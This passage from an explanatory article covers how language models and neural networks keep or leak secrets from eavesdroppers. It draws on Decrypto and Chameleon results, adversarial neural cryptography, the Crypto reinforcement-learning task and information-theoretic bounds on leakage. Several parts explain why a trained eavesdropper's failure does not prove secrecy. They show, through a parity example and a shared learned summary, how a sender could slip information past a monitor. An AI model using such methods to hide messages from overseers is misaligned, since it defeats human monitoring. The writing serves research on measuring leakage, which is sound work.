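| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.3 | 47% | 18.7 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 37% | 17.3 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15 | 20% | 18.7 | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14 | 20% | 12.7 | 17% |

The counts are totals over ten games, averaged over three runs. The original human allies misunderstood 11 codes. DeepSeek-R1 was thus good at eavesdropping but poor as an ally, even though the ally's job should be easier because the ally knows the keywords. But the replays put the substitute allies at a disadvantage, since the senders had written their hints for a particular human partner and couldn't adapt when a model misunderstood them. With only ten games, one game changes a win rate by ten percentage points. All the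 models date from 2024 and early 2025.

Another test may help explain why models choose poor hints. After a model had given its hints, Lupu and colleagues asked it to predict the eavesdropper's guess. The eavesdropper intercepted about 52% of codes, but every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted an interception on nearly every turn. The others did so even in the first round, when the eavesdropper had no basis for a guess, and even when the researchers stressed in the prompt that the eavesdropper did not know the keywords.

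Karabag and colleagues conclude that models leak the secret in *The Chameleon* because they try to strike a balance but underestimate how much others can infer. Without instructions, Llama's hidden states matched an openness of about 6 out of 10. The results from *Decrypto* complicate this explanation, because models there overestimated what the eavesdropper would infer and gave the hints anyway. Both results are consistent with a model that doesn't work out how the message looks to someone who lacks the secret. If so, warning the model that an eavesdropper is clever may not help much.

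### Codes that networks learn

Neural networks can also learn a code by training against an eavesdropper. In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (2016), Martín Abadi and David Andersen gave a sender network and an ally network a shared key, and trained a third network to reconstruct the messages without the key. They trained the sender and the ally, without specifying a cipher, to keep the ally's reconstructions accurate and the eavesdropper's close to chance.

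Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them for results, now use a small task of this kind called Crypto. In its usual form, the sender and an ally share a one-bit key, and the sender has to pass the ally one bit while an eavesdropper listens. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) trained agents on this task and five others in *Action-Graph Policies*. Averaged over five runs, their method ended with a higher total reward than any of the established methods they compared it with.

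That result is weak evidence of secrecy, because the reward for Crypto usually combines the ally's accuracy with the eavesdropper's errors, and a higher return could come from either. A one-time pad achieves the best possible result: the ally recovers the bit every time, and the eavesdropper is right half the time. Comparing the agents' two success rates with these figures would show how close they came.

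The method also gives each agent, before it acts, a learned summary of what all the agents observe and which actions they could take. This is useful for coordinating drones, the sort of problem Gupta and colleagues have in mind. But in Crypto, such a summary could carry the secret from the sender to the ally without using the public channel.

Even a direct measurement of the eavesdropper's success would not prove secrecy, because it covers only one eavesdropper. Suppose the eavesdropper hears M and gives the true secret the probability q(X|M). Under the logarithmic loss used earlier, its average loss is never less than the equivocation, H(X|M), so

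I(X;M) ≥ H(X) − E[−log₂ q(X|M)].

Training an eavesdropper gives a lower bound on the leakage. If the eavesdropper does no better than chance, that bound is zero. Every code leaks at least zero, so this result doesn't prove secrecy, which would require an upper bound.

One eavesdropper can recover an entire secret from a message that another learns nothing from. Suppose a sender without a key hides a bit in the parity of 100 random digits. An eavesdropper that adds up all 100 is right every time, while one that looks for patterns in fewer digits is right half the time. Neural networks often fail to learn parities of many digits by gradual correction, so a sender could defeat a neural network eavesdropper in training and still leak the whole secret to one that adds up the digits.

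In 2002, Wolfgang Kinzel and Ido Kanter described an early scheme in which two neural networks agree on a key by learning from each other's public outputs. Alexander Klimov, Anton Mityagin and Adi Shamir found that an eavesdropper with a similar network was unlikely to arrive at the same key, but they broke the scheme in three other ways. More recently, AI agents reconstructed faces from radio signals that an older attack could hardly ever read.

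Researchers don't need to train an eavesdropper to measure leakage in a task as small as Crypto. If the sender has only a few possible signals, researchers can calculate the leakage exactly from the probability of each signal for each value of the secret, averaged over the keys. Messages in ordinary language have too many possible wordings for this. The leakage figures for SNEAK and the guessing rates in *The Chameleon* and *Decrypto* are therefore minimums, and a stronger eavesdropper could raise them even if the sender said the same things.
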